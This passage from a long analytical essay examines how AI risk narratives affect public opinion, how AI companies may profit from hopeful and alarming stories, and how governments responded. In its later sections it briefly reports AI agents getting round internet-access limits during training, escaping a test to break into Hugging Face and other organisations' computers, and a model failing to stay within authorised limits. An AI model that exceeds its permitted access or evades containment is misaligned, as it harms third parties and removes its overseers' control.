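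Accounts of the study for general readers put more emphasis on the individual dates. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports both that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one. But one forecast can have a statistically significant effect and the other not, even when the effects are almost the same size. Suppose the 2060 forecast raises worry by 0.20 points and the 2026 forecast by 0.17, in a study too small to distinguish effects under 0.18 from zero. Only the 2060 effect is significant, though the two differ by just 0.03. The abstract doesn't rank the dates, and the safest reading is that the year made little difference.

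Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, a psychological account of how distance in time affects people's judgement of risk. If a nearer date made the threat more concrete, the 2026 group should have been the most alarmed. They explain the result by saying that beliefs about automation are hard to change. Even people who hear that human-level AI may be a few years away don't much revise their expectations, so they have no new reason to want a policy. They also suspect that a forecast for 2060 sounded more believable than one for 2026, and they cite other research in which bringing a risk closer did not increase support for measures against it.

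The study didn't vary how credible the forecasts were, so the explanation is a guess, though a reasonable one. For example, a nurse who doubted in March 2024 that a machine could replace her within two years was right. Distrust of government may also play a part, since people who doubt that it can regulate AI can become more worried without seeing any use in a new programme.

The experiment's three forecasts told readers when AI would arrive, but not how fast it would then improve. AI could match people in 2030 and take another thirty years to pull far ahead, or match them in 2060 and pull far ahead within a month.

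### What happens when a politician tells the story?

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. About 3,300 of them read nothing, and the rest read one of three short speeches about automation and AI. The speeches presented the rival stories as the views of an invented politician.

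The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised not to let "misplaced fears" hold technology back. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages, and profits flowing to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced politician called the future uncertain, said either set of predictions might come true, and promised both kinds of policy. All three speeches ended with the same hope for an economy "as humane as it is advanced". Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing.

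Among people who read nothing, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition about it. The table gives the differences from that group in percentage points.

| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Gives pro-market arguments | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | +8.3 | −3.0 |
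| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | +2.9 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear change | no clear change |

The speeches mostly moved people in the expected direction, and the pessimistic one had a larger effect. The optimistic speech's effect on the wish for intervention is the least certain result in the first column. It is statistically significant only after adjustment for differences between the groups in age, job and so on. The effects also varied by country. The pessimistic speech raised the wish for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but by only 2.7 in Germany, which could be due to chance. The optimistic speech lowered it by 5.7 points in the United States and left it unchanged in Italy.

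The results were much less consistent when Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies, letting participants choose as many as they liked from a list of nine. Every speech, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for curbing big technology companies, for redistribution and for education. The optimistic speech praised unrestricted technological progress, so its argument should not have made people more willing to curb technology companies. It seems more likely that any political speech about AI reminds people that the government could act. A tax on robots was an exception, as people who had read the pessimistic speech were clearly more favourable to it than those who had read the optimistic one.

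Other researchers have also found that people distinguish between ways of responding to AI. Battiston and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment by Massimo Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of language models doing the main tasks of their own jobs. The videos affected the workers' support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not their views on ordinary redistribution. In research by Sophie Borwein and others, candidates who promised to protect workers gained less from blaming automation and AI than from blaming other economic shocks, such as companies moving jobs abroad.

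About two months after the main survey, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again. They no longer found any difference between the groups in the wish for intervention or in support for any policy. By then Donald Trump had won the election and the German government had collapsed, which may have weakened the effect of one short speech. The second survey was also fairly small. If each group had about 750 people, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be around 5 points, so the survey could have missed a lingering effect of two or three points.

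### Why people with opposed beliefs moved closer together

Battiston and colleagues could test whether hopeful and fearful people would each embrace the speech that matched their view and end up further apart, as one might expect. They had asked everyone beforehand to describe in their own words what AI was doing to jobs. A language model classed 37 per cent of the answers as pessimistic, 23 per cent as balanced and 11 per cent as optimistic. The rest gave no clear view.

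People changed their views most when a speech contradicted what they already believed. The optimistic speech reduced the wish for intervention only among pessimists, while the pessimistic and balanced speeches raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. Suppose that 80 per cent of pessimists and 40 per cent of optimists want the government to intervene, and that everyone then hears the pessimistic speech. Support might rise to only 82 per cent among pessimists, who already knew the arguments, but to 55 per cent among optimists, who hadn't thought much about job losses. The gap between the two groups would shrink from 40 points to 27.

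A ceiling effect may explain part of this. If almost everyone in a group already answers yes to a yes-or-no question, the share can't rise much further, however strongly the speech confirms the group's views. A ceiling doesn't explain why pessimists were the ones who softened when they read the optimistic speech, but they also had more room to move in that direction, so a scale with more than two answers would have been a better test.

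Battiston and colleagues measure the overall spread of opinion by multiplying the share of people who take the optimistic side by the share who take the pessimistic side, and then by four. The index is 1 if half the public takes each side and 0 if one side has no one. The index, based on the petitions people chose, fell most after the balanced speech, by 0.095. It fell by 0.037 after the optimistic speech and rose by 0.013 after the pessimistic one.

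The effect also depended on the listener. The speeches increased polarisation among people over 65, people neither working nor studying, people who dislike technology, and people whose jobs are highly exposed to AI. Among the over-65s, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points, which is hard to attribute to chance, even given how many subgroups the researchers examined.

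Two features of the experiment probably made agreement easier than it would be in everyday life. Participants were assigned messages at random, so some pessimists had to read the case for optimism, whereas people at home can stop reading. The politician also belonged to no party, and a Democrat who hears the same words from a named Republican may react mainly to the speaker.

### Which stories get people to act?

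Battiston and colleagues offered participants three Change.org petitions, one matching each speech. Neither the optimistic nor the balanced speech clearly increased support for its own petition. The optimistic speech reduced support for the pessimistic petition by 2.3 percentage points, and the balanced speech reduced support for the optimistic one by 3.4 points, more than a quarter of its supporters. Most of these people chose to sign nothing. The effect was concentrated among people who had no settled view beforehand, and hearing that the future is uncertain gives them a good reason to wait.

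The paper's subtitle claims that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. That is too broad, because the pessimistic speech did not reduce willingness to sign.

A larger drop came after the survey questions ended. About 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only 320 went to the site and signed one. That is under 3 per cent of all participants, and roughly one in fifteen of those who had said yes. The polling company allowed the link only at the end of the questionnaire, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Over half of the signatures went to the balanced petition, about a third to the pessimistic one and 12 per cent to the optimistic one. The researchers could count how many readers of each speech clicked on the link, but they couldn't tell which speech each signer had read.

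Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) work for organisations that want the public to demand stronger AI rules. To find out which messages to use, they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Participants saw four messages at a time, from a set of 18 on six themes, and chose which would make them most and least likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person did this 15 times.

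Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their breakdown it ranks fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

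A forced choice like this ranks the messages, which can exaggerate small differences between them. If message A would move 30 people in 100 to sign something and message B would move 29, everyone might still pick A over B every time. The exercise had no control group that saw no messages, and it measured what people predicted they would do, which the Change.org petitions suggest is a poor guide to what they actually do. With three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can also lower a whole theme's score. Mental health scored badly largely because of a line about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore".

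In the focus groups that accompanied this research, people cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely thought of it as a political matter. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or keep their jobs. A message about jobs can therefore come first in a test without leading to political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction is a hard theme. People avoid reminders of death, engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives, and underestimate exponential growth. The last reason bears directly on sudden takeoff. If an ability doubles every four months, it is 512 times greater after three years. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same amount to be added every four months will guess that it is only ten times greater. A scenario such as *AI 2027* will seem absurd to that person, however good the argument is. All three tendencies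 are familiar from other fields, but the campaigners concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the 2023 statement on extinction and the first international AI safety summit. In August 2025, the press reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot, and searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" rose sharply. His death apparently led more people to look up regulation than years of extinction warnings had, though search counts are a crude measure and a news event isn't an experiment.

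### What an hour of argument can do

A headline takes seconds to read, so small effects are no surprise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a much more intensive exposure, a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after.

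Audience members twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and the mean from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The mean describes the change better because respondents had to choose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent and 60–80 per cent, so a few people moving from one range to the next could shift the median by a large amount. Sixty-one per cent of the audience gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

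Newcomers moved most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up (%) | Went down (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

The result in the bottom row depends on two people who lowered their estimates, so it is weak evidence that experts found the talk unpersuasive. The rest of the pattern fits the experiment in which machine learning experts read short texts about AI risk and barely changed their minds.

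The study had no control group, but this matters less than usual because little else is likely to have changed people's views of AI during that hour, and careless answers would have moved about as many people down as up. A bigger problem is that people filled in the second survey straight after hearing the speaker, in the same room, and may have felt some pressure to agree. Forty people answered only the first survey, and the unconvinced may have been more likely to leave. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93 per cent of them already thought the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 96 per cent afterwards. Soares gave the talk and also co-wrote the study, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later.

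### From believing to acting

In these studies, the effects tend to be smaller on what respondents will do about AI than on what they think AI might do. Battiston's experiment measured both in the same group of people. The pessimistic speech led 12 more people in 100 to mention job losses and 7 more in 100 to want politicians to intervene, but it did not detectably increase the number willing to sign a petition.

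A person who accepts that AI may destroy jobs will want the government to intervene only if she thinks it can help, and will give her signature only if she thinks it counts. The story didn't supply either of these beliefs. Menon and Zhang's readers became more worried, but they didn't come to want anything new.

Stories may still affect what people do, because the experiments are too small to detect a modest effect. Suppose that a speech makes 7 more people in 100 willing to sign a petition and that one in fifteen of them follows through. The share who sign would rise from about 3 per cent to about 3.5 per cent. To detect that reliably, researchers would need about 20,000 people in each group, several times as many as Battiston and colleagues had. Half a per cent of American adults is more than a million people, and a movement of that size could put pressure on a legislature.

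Belief and worry are easier to change, at least briefly. Hoes and Gilardi shifted beliefs about catastrophe with five headlines, and Soares shifted them further with a longer argument and a willing audience. But of the five teams, only Battiston and colleagues checked later whether an effect had lasted, and they found that it hadn't. Polls also show no sign of a large lasting effect, since about as many Americans thought AI was moving too fast after the warnings of September 2026 as before.

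None of the five teams isolated suddenness. Their texts varied the kind of harm, the date or the tone, so we can't tell whether readers who became more worried about extinction pictured it happening quickly. A cheap, direct test could tell two groups that by 2045 AI will surpass people at nearly everything and still follow instructions. One group would read that the change takes twenty years, and the other that little changes until the last six months. If the second group worried more, wanted different laws or trusted the authorities less, speed alone would be the cause. A third version, in which the AI stops following instructions, would show whether people fear speed or loss of control.

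Repetition may matter too, because most people hear the story of a sudden takeoff more than once, perhaps from a colleague, then a film, then a chief executive. An idea that seemed absurd the first time may seem merely unlikely the fifth. But people may also start to ignore constant warnings. Researchers could test this by sending one group a story every week for several months and comparing them with people who received it once.

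Politicians also warn that China will win if America slows down, and they speak as Democrats or Republicans. These experiments left out both influences, but random assignment could separate them. One group would read the pessimistic speech with no party attached, as Battiston's participants did, and others would read it under a Democrat's or a Republican's name, with or without a paragraph about China. If the speech still drew optimists and pessimists together when it came from the other party, we would have better reason to hope that the same could happen in an election campaign.

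## Do AI companies gain from the stories they tell?

Many of the people who talk most about superintelligence own large parts of the companies trying to build it. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). Dario Amodei and his six co-founders held about a tenth of the company at the time, a stake worth roughly $150 billion according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

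Critics argue that AI companies profit from both hopeful and frightening stories. A promise of superintelligence makes today's losses look trivial next to what the winner will earn, and it persuades talented engineers that no other job matters as much. A warning also advertises the product, since anything that could end the world must be powerful. Giving the warning makes a company look more responsible than its rivals, which is why The State of AI, a small news site, calls existential risk an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic to discuss. And if alarmed legislators pass strict rules, large companies can afford to follow them, while small competitors may not be able to.

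### How "deep hype" is supposed to work

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, which nobody can check in the present. With ordinary hype, such as a company's promise of a folding phone by spring, customers find out by the promised date whether the company was telling the truth.

He thinks vagueness keeps the money coming. Insulin has a definite use, so a failure would be obvious, but AGI can mean a cure for cancer to one investor and cheap labour to another. Companies supply the missing detail with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined technologies that borrow the authority of science. Real products such as ChatGPT make the fictions more believable, which attracts more investment. The expectation is performative, meaning that it helps to raise the money that sustains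 it.

Belsunces Gonçalves finds nine kinds of uncertainty in the statements of AI leaders. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. In his account, fear is as useful to the companies as hope, because it keeps people's attention and casts the companies as guardians. He notes that Sam Altman, who warns about AGI, also co-founded Worldcoin, an identity and payments business that presents itself as infrastructure for a world with AGI.

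The paper shows that leaders' statements fit this pattern, but it doesn't measure how they affected investors. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, and some of its investors may simply have liked ChatGPT's sales. Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, and so treats every forecast of it as fiction from the start.

His theory is also hard to refute. In his account, predicting early dates creates urgency and predicting late ones avoids accountability, while calling for regulation and opposing it are both ways for the tech elite to control the future. If anything a chief executive could say would count as deep hype, we can't use the theory to tell which executives are exaggerating. Some recent claims are at least easier to check than the ones he studied. In September 2026, Amodei warned that in as little as six months to a year, AI might be able to direct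 a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

### Two essays with the same structure

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks more closely at less material. He compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age", which is about a thousand words long, and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", which is about ten thousand. He finds four moves in both:

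- Each writer presents himself as a sober observer and then prophesies. Amodei criticises leaders who talk about AI like prophets, and goes on to predict that people will live twice as long.
- AGI appears as the next stage of history. Altman runs from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age, and reduces decades of disputed research and investment to "deep learning worked".
- The writers admit risks without letting them affect the conclusion. Altman compares jobs that AI may end to the lamplighter's, which nobody misses.
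- Each company seems indispensable, although neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors. Amodei names Anthropic only twice.

Altman and Amodei tell the same story even though they are rivals with good reason to sound different, so Barkett concludes that their position pushes them towards it. He says this is "not evidence of bad faith". An honest person running such a company might write much the same essay. Barkett accepts that the essays also work as signals to investors, but thinks that, more basically, they create the role of steward of humanity's future, which the two companies then fill.

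Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett acknowledges that he has no comparable company in a different position and no evidence about readers. Good and Vinge also made superhuman machines sound close to inevitable, decades earlier and with no AI company to promote, so the second move may come from the idea itself. The fourth move is harder to explain that way.

Barkett wants settings in which AI companies have to appear openly as businesses with interests of their own. A share offering is one.

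### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus for Anthropic's IPO devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, used 38 pages for its risks when it went public in June. The filing is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Investors can sue a company for leaving out important risks, so its lawyers have a strong reason to list them.

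In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz found that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an everyday engineering problem. He thinks the company was trying to sound as normal as possible. Weeks earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and had written that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. If warnings of extinction helped sell shares, Anthropic would have had reason to put his estimate near the front of the prospectus.

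The charge is better supported for the hopeful stories, which companies use to attract investors. Anthropic told investors that AI could reshape the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Mowshowitz says the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or achieving the recursive self-improvement that Good described, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, observes that much of SpaceX's pitch depended on AGI or superintelligence being close.

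The timing of the offering is weaker evidence. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft prospectus, and Amodei published his essay on pacing on 12 September, so he did call for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares. But he had been warning about AI for years. Investors' estimates of the company's value also moved for more ordinary reasons, falling from as much as $2 trillion to around $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances in October, then further after technology shares dropped in November. The shares eventually sold for $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The warnings didn't scare buyers away, but the price doesn't show whether they attracted any.

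### The complaint from the industry's supporters

Some supporters of AI think executives' warnings are bad for business. A column republished by Dossier after the midterm elections accuses Amodei of frightening the public about his own product while racing to sell it. It cites a Gallup survey from July in which 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly and 79 per cent expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Neither figure shows that talk of extinction caused the distrust, and worry about jobs seems a more obvious cause. Poll results on the pace of AI also barely changed after September's warnings.

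The column's point about regulation is better supported. Some investors were nervous about a regulatory crackdown and anti-AI feeling when Anthropic went public, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Warnings also carry a legal risk. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. An executive who has spent years describing that harm has made it easier to prove that the company knew about it.

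Warnings can hurt the industry and still help the company that issues them. Suppose they cost AI companies $10 billion through lost customers and new rules, and the company that issued them has a fifth of the market and bears $2 billion of that. If its reputation for caution wins it $3 billion of business from rivals, it comes out $1 billion ahead.

A supplier to the whole industry would share the loss but not the gain, which may help explain why Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, was so hostile to such warnings. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026) quotes him asking in September, about fears of AI hacking, "What better way to create demand than by manufacturing a problem?" Nvidia had just reported $89 billion in quarterly revenue from data centres, so Huang had as strong a reason to dismiss the danger as the labs might have had to exaggerate it.

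### Would strict rules protect the biggest companies?

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its leading companies. Suppose every AI developer must pay $20 million a year for outside audits. Anthropic, which had about $35 billion in revenue over the year to September 2026, would spend less than 0.1 per cent of that on the audits. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 40 per cent of its revenue, and might give up or sell itself to a larger company.

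Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, so that the companies asking for the rules also pay for them. A rule that helps big companies may still be worth having. Expensive drug trials, for example, shield large drug makers from small competitors, but they also protect patients from bad drugs. Not all AI companies lobby for strict rules, and OpenAI's president has helped fund a political network that wants looser ones.

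A company's specific proposals reveal more about what it stands to gain than its general support for regulation does. In his September essay, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators in AI companies and asked for narrow antitrust exemptions so that competitors could discuss safety and the pace of development. Such exemptions may be the only way for each company to slow down without being overtaken. But companies allowed to agree to slow down could also use the agreement to protect themselves from competition.

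Days after the essay, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would lead evaluations of its models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Public companies pay their financial auditors too, which creates a familiar conflict of interest. The capture argument is persuasive here, and one remedy would be for a regulator to choose the evaluator and charge the company a fee.

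### What did caution cost in 2026?

We wouldn't expect companies to give up much because of their warnings if the warnings were only marketing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments and a halt to outside cyber evaluations.

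OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent got round limits on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

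OpenAI had also put off its own IPO. Altman explained that the company had work to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He later said that going public during such a change could push OpenAI to put investors ahead of safety (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*). But the finance chief had already told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027, or possibly sooner, and OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March (Financial Express, 2026, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*). By the end of September it was seeking at least $30 billion more from private investors.

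| Act | Likely cost | Why a purely commercial company might do it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays its IPO | Small | It can raise money privately |
| Anthropic pays for outside evaluation | At least $1 billion over five years | Customers and regulators trust tested models |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Weeks of delay | More break-ins could bring lawsuits and new laws |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales, and ground lost to Anthropic | Customers may reject a model that exceeds its instructions |

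The pauses came after AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests. A company would have reason to pause after such a failure whether or not it cared about the people at risk, just as a car maker would stop production if its cars' brakes failed.

The shelved release is better evidence of sincerity because it was a bigger sacrifice. OpenAI held back its competing release when Anthropic had just brought out Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz considered clearly the best model available. But a month later he was already looking ahead to version 6.2, so the sacrifice may have been only a delay.

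How much such an act should change our minds depends on how likely a purely commercial company would be to do the same. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a company sincerely fears its models. Suppose also that a sincere company would shelve a model like this nine times in ten, and a purely commercial one six times in ten, to avoid lawsuits. Shelving the model should then raise your estimate only to 60 per cent. If a purely commercial company would shelve it just one time in ten, your estimate should rise to 90 per cent.

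By this standard, a company would be most convincing if it slowed down alone, with no recent accident and no law requiring it. Anthropic doesn't promise to do that. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that it will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing* points out that Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. The release is consistent with Anthropic believing that slowing down alone would achieve nothing, and also with it wanting the sales.

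Caution is often profitable. Amodei has argued that business customers want models they can understand and control (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). If he is right, the public benefits whatever his motives are, at least until the most profitable model is a dangerous one. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion on computing over the coming decades, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026), and that commitment will make it harder to turn such a model down.

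### How much weight does an interested witness deserve?

A smoke alarm salesman who tells you that your house is on fire may be right, but his word is weaker evidence because he wants to make a sale and might have said the same thing if there were no fire. You would look for smoke, or ask a neighbour who has nothing to sell.

Motives are also easy to invent. A determined critic could have explained Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown as an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead if the company was ahead of its rivals, or to gain time to catch up if it was behind. Mowshowitz thinks it had in fact been struggling against OpenAI that summer.

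Investors can also gain from the stories they tell about AI companies. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Brad Gerstner, whose firm invested early in Anthropic, promoted the IPO at a conference three days before the company's shares began trading. He called it one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. He may well be right, but his firm stood to gain from demand for the shares.

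Campaigners and evaluators depend on donors, some of whom have also invested in AI. Zhou notes that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021, and that Moskovitz's fortune also supports Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety work rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. METR, whose measurements many forecasters rely on, received funding commitments of about $71 million within half a year. An organisation that studies dangerous AI might find it harder to raise money if AI turned out to be harmless. Outsiders can guard against any resulting bias better by examining METR's methods than by guessing at its motives.

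Critics of hype can also gain from the stories they tell. Belsunces Gonçalves works at the Barcelona university that hosted the first Hype Studies Conference in 2025, and scholars in a new field have an incentive to find its subject everywhere. Maréchal, who also attacks the industry's promises, thinks its leaders believe them and calls their outlook a cult. If she is right, the leaders aren't marketing cynically, but their sincerity doesn't make the promises more likely to come true.

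People who speak against their own financial interest deserve more trust. Jacob Coxon resigned from his job as an Anthropic researcher in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and he left before his shares vested, according to NDTV. That is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he is right, since colleagues with access to much the same information stayed.

Anthropic said that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. People can debate whether that is enough without knowing what Amodei privately believes, although someone outside Anthropic should check the figure.

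## How have governments and legislatures responded to the warnings?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". No leading developer paused. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the statement, which didn't commit anyone to stop work.

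### From extinction to competition

Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the second text's phrase about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). In November, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They called the matter urgent because of AI's "rapid and uncertain rate of change", which falls short of predicting a sudden takeoff.

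By February 2025, governments' language had changed. France called its meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit. The closing statement, which the United States and Britain declined to sign, listed "making innovation in AI thrive" among its priorities and contained no warning of catastrophe. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, saying he had come to talk about opportunity. Von der Leyen, who had warned of extinction in 2023, said that "the AI race is far from being over" and that Europe could still win a place in it.

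Britain and the United States also renamed their AI Safety Institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and in the same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled American ones. Both events gave officials reasons to talk about competition, so that talk does not mean governments had looked into the danger and found it smaller.

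Bareis and colleagues think fear of extinction had already done lasting damage to policy by then. They cite von der Leyen's speech, the appointment of Yoshua Bengio to help lead work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a Californian bill aimed at harms from "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". In 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, they found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of who owns AI or how institutions use it. But California's governor vetoed the bill, and the Paris summit hardly suggests that governments were committed to policies based on fear. Bareis and colleagues also ran their search in September 2024 and left out blogs and books, where they say most of the debate takes place. They count Vance's ties to Marc Andreessen among the ways the idea of existential risk reached the centre of US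 policy, although Vance argued in Paris against dwelling on safety.

### What Congress had heard before September 2026

A bipartisan House task force adopted "Take an Incremental Approach" as one of its principles in December 2024, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). This approach is sensible if AI advances gradually, because legislators can correct each law as they learn, but it is much less useful if the important changes happen within a few months.

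By the following summer, members of Congress were nonetheless raising the possibility of a sudden leap. The House Select Committee on the CCP held a hearing on competition with China, the transcript of which is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025). According to Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a "rogue AI army". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked whether a rival could achieve strategic surprise by automating AI research. Mowshowitz welcomed the question but thought there was still far too much talk of beating China.

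Officials still usually discussed AI in terms of competition. Obernolte, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, told a House science subcommittee in January 2026 that Congress needed "a competitive vision for American leadership". In April, however, members of Congress also discussed AI's dangers at a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", just after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, hoped that AI would cure diseases, but could also imagine Congress doing nothing for ten years until "the house is on fire". According to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), other members brought up fake pornography and federal workers pasting sensitive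 data into chatbots, and one asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

By June, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte, a Republican, had drafted a bill of nearly 270 pages. It would make large frontier developers report critical safety incidents and would stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. A Republican co-sponsor defended the restriction on states, saying a patchwork of fifty state laws would leave America behind China.

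In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. Separately that month, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI research through international agreement. IFP, a Washington think tank, breaks their case into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good safeguard.

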